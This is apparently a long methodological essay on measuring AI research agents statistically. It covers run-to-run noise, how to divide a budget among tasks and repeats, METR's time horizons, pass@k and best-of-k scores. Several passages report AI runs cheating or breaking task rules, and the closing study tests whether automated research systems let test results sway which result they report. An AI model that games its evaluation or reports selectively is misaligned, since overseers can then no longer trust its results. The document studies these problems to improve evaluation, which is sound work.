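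The two best agents, The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch, had average improvements of 0.193 and 0.192, on a scale where 1 is the distance between a task's theoretical worst and best scores. The AI Scientist v2 explores a tree of possible solutions in four stages. Autoresearch makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the validation score improves. They won 58.5 and 57.4 percent of their task-by-task comparisons with the other agents.

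With 54 runs per agent, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.54 run-to-run standard deviations in average score across these tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the detectable difference would be 0.027, and confirming a gap of 0.001 would take about 40,000 runs per agent. A difference in judgment is even harder to detect because its effect on the score is diluted. If choosing a good direction improved a run's score by one standard deviation, one agent would have to choose it 54 percentage points more often than the other for the study to reliably detect the difference. The near-tie is therefore poor evidence that a simple strategy chooses as well as a complex one.

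Zou and colleagues also calculated twelve measures of each run's behavior. Four describe exploration, using a separate model that converts each version of the code into a list of numbers so that similar programs get similar numbers. They cover how far the versions spread out, how far the agent got from the starting code, how many distinct groups of solutions it tried per step, and whether it searched in a few main directions or scattered its attempts. Four more track the timing of progress: the average of the best score so far, the step of the first improvement, the step of the best result, and the share of the gain that came in the second half. The last four are the gap between validation and test results, the proportion of steps that ran properly, the number of tokens, and the running time.

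These measures clearly separated the two leaders. Both moved far from the starting code in a few main directions, but Autoresearch made its gains early, while The AI Scientist v2 started slowly and made more of its gains late. Process measures can therefore distinguish agents with the same final scores, although a difference in behavior doesn't show which agent has better judgment.

Across the runs, early improvement, distance from the starting code and concentration in a few directions were associated with higher final scores. The number of distinct groups of solutions, the tokens used and the running time were not. If all 324 runs were independent, the study could reliably detect a correlation as small as about 0.16. But runs of the same agent on the same task resemble one another. If each of the 108 combinations of agent and task counts as one observation, the smallest reliably detectable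 correlation rises to about 0.27. Testing whether a habit that distinguishes one agent from another leads to better results requires comparing agents, and with only six of them, the smallest reliably detectable correlation is about 0.92.

Some of the associations may also partly result from how the measures are defined. If two runs progress at the same relative pace, the one with the higher final score will also have a higher average of the best score so far. Distance from the starting code measures how much an agent changed the code, not how well it chose what to change, so an agent could get a high value by making large, useless changes.

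Zou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on correlations. They noticed that Autoresearch did well on tasks where many small changes helped, but got stuck on tasks where few did. They then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls. It had a higher average improvement and win rate than any of the six original agents. They describe this result as preliminary support for their explanation. Changing only the rule for choosing the next step tests that rule more directly than comparing agents that differ in many ways.

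### METR's judgment tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

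The first result is stronger evidence the more designs there were, but Newsroom America does not give the number. If there were 10, a model that produced useful designs 26 percent of the time would still have had a 5 percent chance of producing no useful ones. With 100 designs, a model with a success rate of about 3 percent would have had the same chance.

Researchers also can't rank models using a task that every model fails. If two models each produce 20 designs and one produces no useful ones, the other would need at least five for the difference to be statistically significant. If researchers scored designs on a scale from poor to excellent instead of counting the useful ones, they could detect progress before any design was good enough to use.

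Evaluation design is close to real prioritization, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. But every design takes an expert's time to judge, and experts may disagree about what is useful. Scoring arguments is easier to repeat. Each argument is a short, separate item, so an evaluator could collect hundreds of nearly independent observations without waiting for a long run to finish. However, a model might become good at scoring philosophical arguments and remain poor at choosing experiments.

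### Whether a decision score tracks research value

The hypothetical example assumed that the evaluator knows which direction is good. In real research, someone has to decide what makes a choice good before its consequences are clear. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, propose one definition for use inside a research agent. A language model compares proposed experiments two at a time by three criteria: the immediate improvement each is likely to bring, how much it would reduce uncertainty about what to do next, and the value of the follow-up work it would make possible. The comparisons give each proposal a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the overall priority is

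(improvement + β × information + γ × follow-up) / (1 + β + γ).

The system changes the weights β and γ during a project, depending on recent progress and the remaining budget. An evaluator who borrowed this score would have to choose the weights, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose proposal A scores 0.8 for improvement, 0.2 for information and 0.2 for follow-up, while proposal B scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. A wins by 0.8 to 0.3 if both weights are 0, but B wins by 0.57 to 0.40 if both are 1. The scores also depend on which proposals are compared, so the evaluator would have to score both agents' proposals together.

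In the MIRA study, the judge preferred untrained MIRA's research process in 53 pairs on HillClimbBench-CPU and MIRA-AC's in 45 when it didn't have the gold scores. But the gold scores favored MIRA-AC by 55 to 45. *Learning What to Investigate Next* concludes that MIRA-AC won through decisions with larger effects, not through a uniformly better process.

The evidence for this reversal is weak, because neither split differs reliably from an even one. With about 100 pairs, the study could reliably detect only a split of about 64 to 36 or wider. The totals are also consistent with the judge's preferred side winning as many as 90 of the 100 pairs, or none of them. Testing whether a decision score tracks research value requires comparing the verdict with the result for each pair.

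A judge who scores decisions by what the agent knew at the time might give good marks to a decision that results in a gold score of 0. In one Symbolic Regression problem, MIRA-AC found an equation whose error on the proxy test was about a thousandth of the previous equation's. The outer loop had earlier noted that equations of this kind might fail outside the observed range, but it submitted the equation anyway. The equation got a gold score of 0, while untrained MIRA's simpler equation got 0.9998. The researchers considered the choice reasonable given the available measurements.

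In a Physics Discovery problem, MIRA-AC correctly identified a force law early, then used its remaining experiments to improve a secondary proxy score and finished with a gold score below 0.001. On another problem in the same environment, running one more experiment helped. MIRA-AC varied a single property of a particle to distinguish between two possible laws, and got a gold score of 1.000, compared with 0.005 for untrained MIRA. A decision score that always rewarded further experiments would rate both choices highly, so a useful score must account for what the agent still needed to find out.

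A good decision can also fail through bad luck, so these cases don't make final scores the better measure of judgment. Before relying on a decision score, though, an evaluator can check it against final scores. In the hypothetical example, the choice of direction accounts for about a quarter of the variance in final scores, so a perfect record of the choices would correlate at about 0.5 with those scores. A decision score with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.35. Detecting a correlation of that size reliably takes about 60 runs of one configuration, compared with the 1,600 per arm needed to compare the two agents by final score.

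This check doesn't rule out bias between agents. A judge might correctly recognize the better runs of each agent but also prefer the way one agent writes its plans. Suppose the agents are equally good and this preference makes the judge favor one of them in 55 percent of pairs. With about 780 independent pairs, the evaluator would have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the agents' judgment that doesn't exist. More runs would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Hiding the agents' names doesn't help if the judge can recognize their style, but rewriting all plans in a common format might.

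An evaluator could also avoid much of the correlation within runs by giving both agents the same saved state of a project and asking each for its next decision. MIRA suits this test because it saves the project record between decisions and starts each decision with a fresh context. If the states come from different projects, each pair of decisions is close to an independent observation. The evaluator could then carry out both choices several times with the same executor to estimate their value. This would test how well an agent chooses from a given state, but not whether an agent that has spent days on its own idea can recognize that it should drop the idea.

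## Dividing a budget among tasks, runs and graders

An evaluator with budget for more measurements can add tasks, repeat runs on existing tasks, or grade finished runs again. The best choice depends on where most of the uncertainty comes from and how much of the budget each addition would use. It also depends on whether the evaluator wants to describe the agent's performance on these tasks alone or on similar tasks in general.

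### The three parts of the variance

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, an agent makes R runs on each, and a judge grades every run G times. The variance of the agent's average score is

σ²task/T + σ²run/(TR) + σ²grade/(TRG).

Here σ²task is the variance of the agent's true averages across tasks, σ²run is the typical variance among runs on one task, and σ²grade is the variance among gradings of one run (the grader noise described earlier). The formula divides each variance by the number of independent draws from its source.

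Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for tasks, 15 for runs and 10 for gradings. With 10 tasks, 3 runs per task and 2 gradings per run, tasks contribute 400/10 = 40 to the variance of the mean score, runs contribute 225/30 = 7.5 and gradings contribute 100/60 = 1.7. The total is 49.2, so the standard error is 7.0 points. The table compares this design with four others.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Gradings per run | Standard error, tasks like these | Standard error, these tasks only |
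|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The first and last designs both use 30 runs, but spreading the runs over 30 tasks cuts the standard error in the fourth column by a third. With 10 tasks, no number of runs can bring that standard error below 6.3.

### These tasks or tasks like them

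The last column leaves out the task term. If the evaluator only wants to know how well the agent does on these 10 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. Statisticians call the tasks fixed in this case, and sampled when they represent a wider population.

Running the same questions many times can give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy on those questions but not on similar ones. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use. Over these 1,664 runs, it answered 44.2 percent correctly. The 95 percent interval, which treats the questions as a sample of similar ones, was 28.1 to 60.4 percent, or about 16 points on each side. Their variance figures imply that the interval for these 26 questions alone would extend only about 1.5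 points on each side.

For sampled tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by √T, where each task average is taken over that task's runs. This includes run and grading noise, and it can be calculated with only one run per task. The standard error for fixed tasks requires at least two runs per task, because the evaluator has to measure how much runs of the same task differ.

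Papers don't always state whether their conclusions cover only the tasks tested or also future tasks like them. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark records to find the smallest number of tasks that would have led to the same decision as the full set, and it explicitly limits its conclusions to those records. Extending them to future tasks would require a model of how those tasks are drawn. Most benchmarks lack one because their designers choose tasks that are practical to build and score, so an interval for "tasks like these" describes an undefined population.

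### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for every agent. When two agents attempt the same tasks, subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task cancels out this shared difficulty. How well each task suits each agent still affects the difference. One agent may be better at speeding up code and the other at cleaning data, so the average difference depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

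Let r be the correlation between the two agents' true scores across tasks. If both agents have the variances above, the variance of the difference between their averages is

2σ²task(1 − r)/T + 2σ²run/(TR) + 2σ²grade/(TRG).

The standard error of the difference is 5.9 points when both agents run the same 10 tasks and r = 0.8, compared with 9.9 points if each ran a separate set of 10. Separate sets would need nearly three times as many tasks to reach 5.9. Almost half of the remaining variance arises because some tasks suit one agent better than the other, and repeating runs doesn't reduce that part. A claim about these 10 tasks only leaves it out, so the standard error is 4.3 points.

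The benefit of pairing depends on r, the correlation between the two agents' scores on the same tasks. Two versions of one agent usually find the same tasks hard, so pairing helps a lot, but it doesn't help if r is 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the differences between models question by question, along with their standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Wang found that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

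### The best number of repeats

The table above favors more tasks, but it ignores the cost of making them. Suppose each new task costs c_task to build and each run costs c_run, including grading. A budget B then pays for T = B/(c_task + R × c_run) tasks. If σ²run includes the grading noise left in each run's score, the variance of the average is

(σ²task + σ²run/R) × (c_task + R × c_run)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two don't depend on R. Of the others, R × c_run × σ²task grows with R, because money spent on repeats buys fewer tasks, and c_task × σ²run/R shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

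R = √((c_task/c_run) × (σ²run/σ²task)).

In the example, σ²run/σ²task is about 0.56 (225/400, ignoring grading). If a new task costs as much as 16 runs, the best number of runs per task is 3. If it costs as much as one run, the formula gives 0.75, so the evaluator should run each task once. Small departures from the optimum add little variance. In the first case, the variance is 2 percent above the minimum with 2 runs per task, 7 percent above it with 6, and 18 percent above it with 1.

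Several agents can share the cost of building a task. If eight agents use the same benchmark, a task that costs as much as 16 runs adds only the cost of 2 runs to each agent's evaluation, and the best number of repeats falls to about one. Pairing raises the best number of repeats, because shared difficulty cancels and task differences make up less of the variance. For a single comparison of two agents with r = 0.8, it rises from 3 runs per agent to about 5.

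When an evaluator has used every available task and can't build more, only repeats can improve precision.

### Testing the advice on web searches

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared three ways of spending about 34 million tokens. Their agent answers factual questions by making four web searches and reading five of the documents it finds. One version plans all four searches in advance, while the other plans later searches after seeing earlier results. They scored each answer on a 100-point scale by its overlap with the correct answer, and measured the standard error of the difference in score between the two versions.

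| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

As the formula suggests, the design with the most questions was the most precise. The second design would need about 1.3 times as many tokens to match it, and the third about 2.2 times. In the most precise design, planning as the agent went scored 1.66 points higher, but the 95 percent interval (−0.27 to 3.65) included zero, so the result didn't establish which version was better.

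The advantage was less clear in money than in tokens. At the recorded model prices, the 174-question design cost less than half as much as the 446-question design, probably because answering the same question repeatedly meant sending the same documents again, and model providers discount repeated input. Precision per dollar was about the same for both designs and too uncertain to rank them.

Ning and colleagues also found that two runs per question are too few to separate question variance from run variance. On 48 questions with two runs each, questions accounted for 70 percent of the variance and runs for 17 percent. With five runs each, the shares were 32 and 55 percent. The formula for R gives 2.7 times as many repeats with the second pair of shares as with the first. Predicting the standard errors of the three designs didn't require the split. Assuming that the standard error is inversely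 proportional to the square root of the number of questions gave predictions accurate to within 3.5 percent, compared with 4 percent for the full formula.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average score, and differences in how well particular questions suited each model accounted for another 10.5 percent. With the same number of model calls, asking more questions with varied prompts roughly halved the error compared with asking each question three times.

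In both studies, thousands of ready-made questions were available at almost no cost. A research task can take an expert days to build, as the eight in *TasteVal* did, so evaluators of research agents will often have good reason to repeat runs.

### What 8 to 16 trials are enough for

Mustahsan and colleagues are easy to misread as saying that 8 to 16 runs per task are enough to compare agents. Their figure is the number of runs after which a different quantity, the intraclass correlation, stops changing much. This is the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from differences between tasks:

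ICC = σ²task/(σ²task + σ²run).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from differences between questions. It was 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA questions and 0.304 for the older GPT-4o on the hardest ones, so about 70 percent of the variance in that second case came from differences between runs on the same question. The ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Even with a precise ICC estimate, an evaluation can have far too few tasks to tell two agents apart.

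Much of the settling also seems to come from their formula. They estimate σ²task from the spread of the observed task averages but leave out the correction for chance that Wiedmann and colleagues made, so the estimate is too high when there are few runs. If the true ICC were 0.774, the uncorrected formula would give an average of 0.797 with two runs, which is the value they reported. With the correction, estimates from a few runs would still be noisy but not systematically high.

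The ICC is still useful for choosing the number of runs per task, because σ²run/σ²task equals (1 − ICC)/ICC. If a new task costs as much as 10 runs, an ICC of 0.774 implies about 2 runs per task, and an ICC of 0.304 implies about 5.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks over more runs when the budget is fixed. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a 68 percent lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The example assumes that σ²task is five times σ²run, a higher ratio than in any of their measurements. At the lowest ICC they measured, the reduction would still be about 61 percent, if new tasks cost nothing to build.

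### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement shows what happens when a benchmark runs short of suitable tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure as it stood before the latest update. METR launches six independent runs on each task, or about 1,000 runs per model, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results,

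p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, σ²task would be 0.167 and σ²run 0.083. With six runs per task, run-to-run variation would contribute 8 percent of the variance of its average success rate, so unlimited runs per task would shrink the standard error by only 4 percent. By the formula for R, six runs per task would be optimal if a new task cost as much as 72 runs.

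METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. The intervals therefore describe performance on tasks like METR's in general, and they are too wide for questions about those exact tasks. When METR moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, it tested five models on the old tasks with both systems. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). Although these intervals overlap, o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher success rates with the old software in a paired test across tasks.

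### Why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so few results showed the task length at which its success rate dropped. Before a correction to the method, the estimate was about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker, quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), thought that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

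METR's analysis of the uncertainty ranks the choice of tasks first:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35 percent lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40 percent lower for Opus 4.6, small for most others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30 percent lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0 to 60 percent |

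The third row shows how much a result can depend on whether a few tasks suit the model. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that involve optimization. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of runs and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate.

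The shape of the fitted curve can lower a model's estimated time horizon even when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length.

Adding long tasks can narrow the confidence interval around a model's time horizon. In its January update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, the interval shrank by about 40 percent. Adding a third more tasks like the existing ones would shrink it by only about 14 percent, so most of the gain probably came from having more tasks that the model sometimes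 failed. New tasks can also change the estimates. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent, mainly because of chance and the changes to the tasks.

By May, METR had warned that this suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses this with tasks that, according to Newsroom America, should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The previous suite had no tasks that long, so it could have produced such a figure only by extrapolating beyond its data.

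Longer tasks bring another source of error, however, because evaluators will often have to estimate how long the tasks take a person instead of measuring it. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR found that 80 percent of such time estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time, compared with a factor of 3 for one person's measured time.

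Errors in human times affect individual time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14 percent, and that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of time horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. As with pairing, all the models face the same tasks, so the errors largely shift their time horizons together. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

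### Starting both agents from the same point

An evaluator can compare two agents with fewer runs by having both continue from the same saved state, so that random variation before that point doesn't add to the difference between them. Ning and colleagues gave both versions of their agent the same first search and results, and ran that step only once.

This works only if the difference of interest arises after the shared point. In the earlier toy example with 100 steps, the choice of direction contributed 75 of the 79 units of variance. If both agents started just after that choice, comparing how well they carry out the work would take about a twentieth as many runs. But the comparison would not measure which agent chooses better directions. For that, the saved state has to come before the choice, as in the test suggested earlier for MIRA. The saved states should also resemble the situations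 the agents get into on their own.

### Stopping early without extra false alarms

If one agent is far ahead halfway through a study, the remaining runs may be unnecessary. But testing for a difference after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first result beyond 1.96 standard errors, raises the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

A sequential test keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Under Pocock's rule, developed for clinical trials, an evaluator who plans five checks stops early only if the difference exceeds 2.41 standard errors. For a comparison that would normally need 64 runs per arm to detect an effect size of 0.5, the evaluator could check after 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80 runs per arm. If the true effect size is 0.5, the study keeps its 80 percent power and needs a little over 50 runs per arm on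 average. If the agents are equally good, it will nearly always use all 80.

The evaluator must choose the number and timing of the checks in advance, and each batch must be large enough for averages to follow a bell curve. Agent runs also end at different times. If failed runs tend to stop early, the first 16 to finish will include too many failures, so the evaluator should wait for every run in a batch. Stopping the evaluation early also exaggerates the difference. In this example, stopping at the first check requires an observed gap of at least 0.85 standard deviations, while the true gap is 0.5.

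### Giving more runs to the noisier tasks

If an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another, repeating the first task does not make the benchmark average more precise. The variance of that average is lowest when each task's share of the runs is proportional to its run-to-run standard deviation, a rule called Neyman allocation. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent success rate on each task in the third where its results were mixed, moving every run to those tasks would cut the run-to-run part of the variance by two thirds.

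The evaluator doesn't know the tasks' standard deviations in advance, and a noisy task can look consistent in its first few runs. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, estimated each task's variance from 16 pilot responses by each of four models. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) estimates the variances as the runs come in. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, its method reduced the variance of the average by 13 to 34 percent compared with an equal division. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies the same problem for grading, where the best division gives more of the judge's calls to answers that are harder to score consistently.

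These methods reduce only run or grading noise, so they help most when the tasks are fixed. The final average must still weight every task equally, or the noisy tasks would count for more because they had more runs.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model analyzes all tasks and runs together and pulls each task's estimate toward the overall average. With the variances from the first example and three runs per task, it would give a task's own average a weight of 400/(400 + 225/3), or 84 percent, and the overall average the rest. A task that averaged 80 in a benchmark averaging 50 would get an estimate of about 75. This adjustment corrects for the luck that probably contributed to an extreme result. The model does not make the benchmark average more precise when every task has the same number of runs.

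Combining information across models can help more. METR normally fits a separate slope β for each model, but a single slope for all models predicted results on held-out task families better than any alternative it tried. The gain depends on success falling with task length at the same rate for every model. If a new model's success falls more slowly than its predecessors' did, a shared slope will hide the difference.

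In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks and the ability of 26 AI systems together. METR's curve is based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Without this assumption, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The more flexible model also predicted held-out results better.

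Hierarchical models need enough tasks to estimate the spread between them. With only eight, as in *TasteVal*, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between tasks would run from about two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate, even if the runs had no noise. The model's results would then depend heavily on what the evaluator assumes about that spread.

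## Best-of-several scores and selective reporting

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator uses the score of every run. But people often choose among runs, either by openly reporting the best of several or by leaving out the ones that went badly. Both practices raise the reported score without any change in the agent.

### How far the best run exceeds the average

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score rises with the number of runs as follows:

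| Runs | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the average | Chance that the best run beats one run of an equally good agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 98% |

The last column doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. If an evaluator runs one agent ten times and an equally good agent once, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the first agent has a 10 in 11 chance of getting the top score.

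On the HumanEval-like task, where the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, the best of ten runs scores about 55 on average. A developer who compares that score with a single run of an equally good rival will typically claim a lead of about 15 points. Even if the rival's average is one standard deviation higher, the developer's best run will beat the rival's single run about 68 percent of the time.

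Real scores come close to these predictions. In each of the six flight-delay pairings that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran 52 times, the best run that followed the rules scored between 1.8 and 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

Reporting the best run also favors erratic agents. Suppose agent A averages 40 with a standard deviation of 15, and agent B averages 45 with a standard deviation of 5. B is better in a typical run, but the best of ten runs averages 63 for A and 53 for B.

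Comparing each agent's best score from ten runs removes the unfair advantage but wastes data. Across repeated studies, the standard deviation of the best score would be 0.59 times that of a single run's score, compared with 0.32 times for the average of all ten. The best of ten is therefore only about as precise as an average of three runs.

### pass@k, pass^k and best-of-k

For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

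pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both quantities from m runs, of which c succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard estimates, which consider every possible group of k runs among the m:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92 percent. No group of five can consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

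Best-of-k extends pass@k to continuous scores. With the m scores sorted from lowest, s₁, to highest, sₘ, the estimate is

best-of-k = Σ sᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(m, k), for i from k to m.

The fraction is the share of groups in which sᵢ is the highest score. The five runs in the first section scored 30, 30, 40, 50 and 50, so their average is 40 and their best-of-3 score is 49.

For the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single attempt solved 34.4 percent of the 500 software problems. At least one of five attempts solved 52.9 percent, and all five solved 15.5 percent. If every problem had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, these last two figures would be about 88 percent and 0.5 percent. The agent therefore solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. In a typical set of five attempts, some attempts succeed and others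 fail on 37 percent of the problems.

Another model, Devstral-2, solved 34.9 percent on a single attempt in the same scaffold. A table comparing DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 with Devstral-2's pass@1 would show an 18-point gap, even though the two agents perform almost equally well.

The choice of metric matters much less when outcomes are repeatable. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks that took about a minute and a half on average. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. Its pass@1 is 87 percent, its pass@5 is 88 percent, and its pass^5 is 84 percent.

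### When the best run is the right measure

If users can easily check results, they can run an agent several times and keep the best one. Someone who wants a faster program can time ten versions and test whether each gives correct output. The best-of-ten score then describes what the user gets, and the average score understates it. Keeping the best of three runs gave a better flight-delay program for this reason.

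The best run also shows whether agents can do something at all. *Automating ML for Science* reports that, on each of 20 benchmarks, at least one of four agents beat the best published result. The agents' average improvements over those results ranged from 4.4 to 10.4 percent, and the best agent varied by benchmark.

RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, used best-of-k to compare agents with human experts given the same total time. Eight hours allows one eight-hour attempt or 16 half-hour attempts, and the better division may differ between people and agents. A person can use what they learned in the first hours, while an agent may stop making progress and do better by starting again.

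Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, found evidence of such a plateau. They gave their agent's best run on each of five tasks another 12 hours and $10 in model fees, and the results didn't improve. They did not test whether spending the same resources on new runs would have helped more.

A fair best-of-k comparison requires the evaluator to disclose k and give both agents the same total budget. If one agent gets ten runs of ten hours, the other should also get 100 hours, divided however works best for it.

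The evaluator must also choose the best run using data that is not in the final test. If ten equally good models take a 150-problem test like the one in the HumanEval run, the best can score up to about 6 points above average by luck alone. Testing the chosen model on new problems removes this advantage.

Picking the best result can be harder across separate runs than within one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared the test score of the result that did best on validation with the highest test score among all the results. The gap was a particular problem for methods whose attempts shared little information. One suggested explanation, which the study did not test, is that each independent run designs its own validation set, so the validation scores are not on a common scale. An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring every run's result on the same validation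 data.

Choosing the highest score also favors runs that cheat. In the flight-delay ranking, for example, rule-breaking runs were at the top. The evaluator therefore has to check for violations before choosing a score.

### ResearchGym's averages and best runs

Garikaparthi and colleagues built each of their five tasks from an award-winning 2025 paper. The agent gets the paper's data, test code and baseline methods, but not the paper's new method, and has to invent its own. They ran a GPT-5 agent three times per task, with 12 hours and $10 per run. The table gives the agent's scores as a fraction of the score of the paper's own method.

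| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.403 | 0.943 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.165 | 0.494 |
| Matching images and text | 0.626 | 0.963 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.635 | 1.072 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.141 | 0.343 |
| All five | 0.394 | 0.763 |

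The agent appears to come close to expert researchers when judged by its best runs, but its average scores suggest that it usually fails. On the materials-science task, two of the three runs produced no valid result and counted as zero, and a best-of-three score leaves out both failures.

A score near 1 can also mislead. The best run on the first task reached 94 percent of the published method's score but was worse than the baseline the agent received at the start. Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline on its task's main measures. That run, on time series, also beat the published method on one of the two measures but did worse than the baseline on the other.

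### Systems that choose which result to report

Some research systems generate many candidate results and choose among them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether test results influence this choice in two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Researchers normally set test data aside until they have chosen a method, so that the final score measures performance on new data.

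Luo and colleagues invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training. They collected 20 projects and picked five candidates from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed only the test results, giving the best candidate the worst test score and vice versa. Each system chose from each set of five ten times, for 200 choices per condition. If a system ignored test results, the reversal would not affect its choices.

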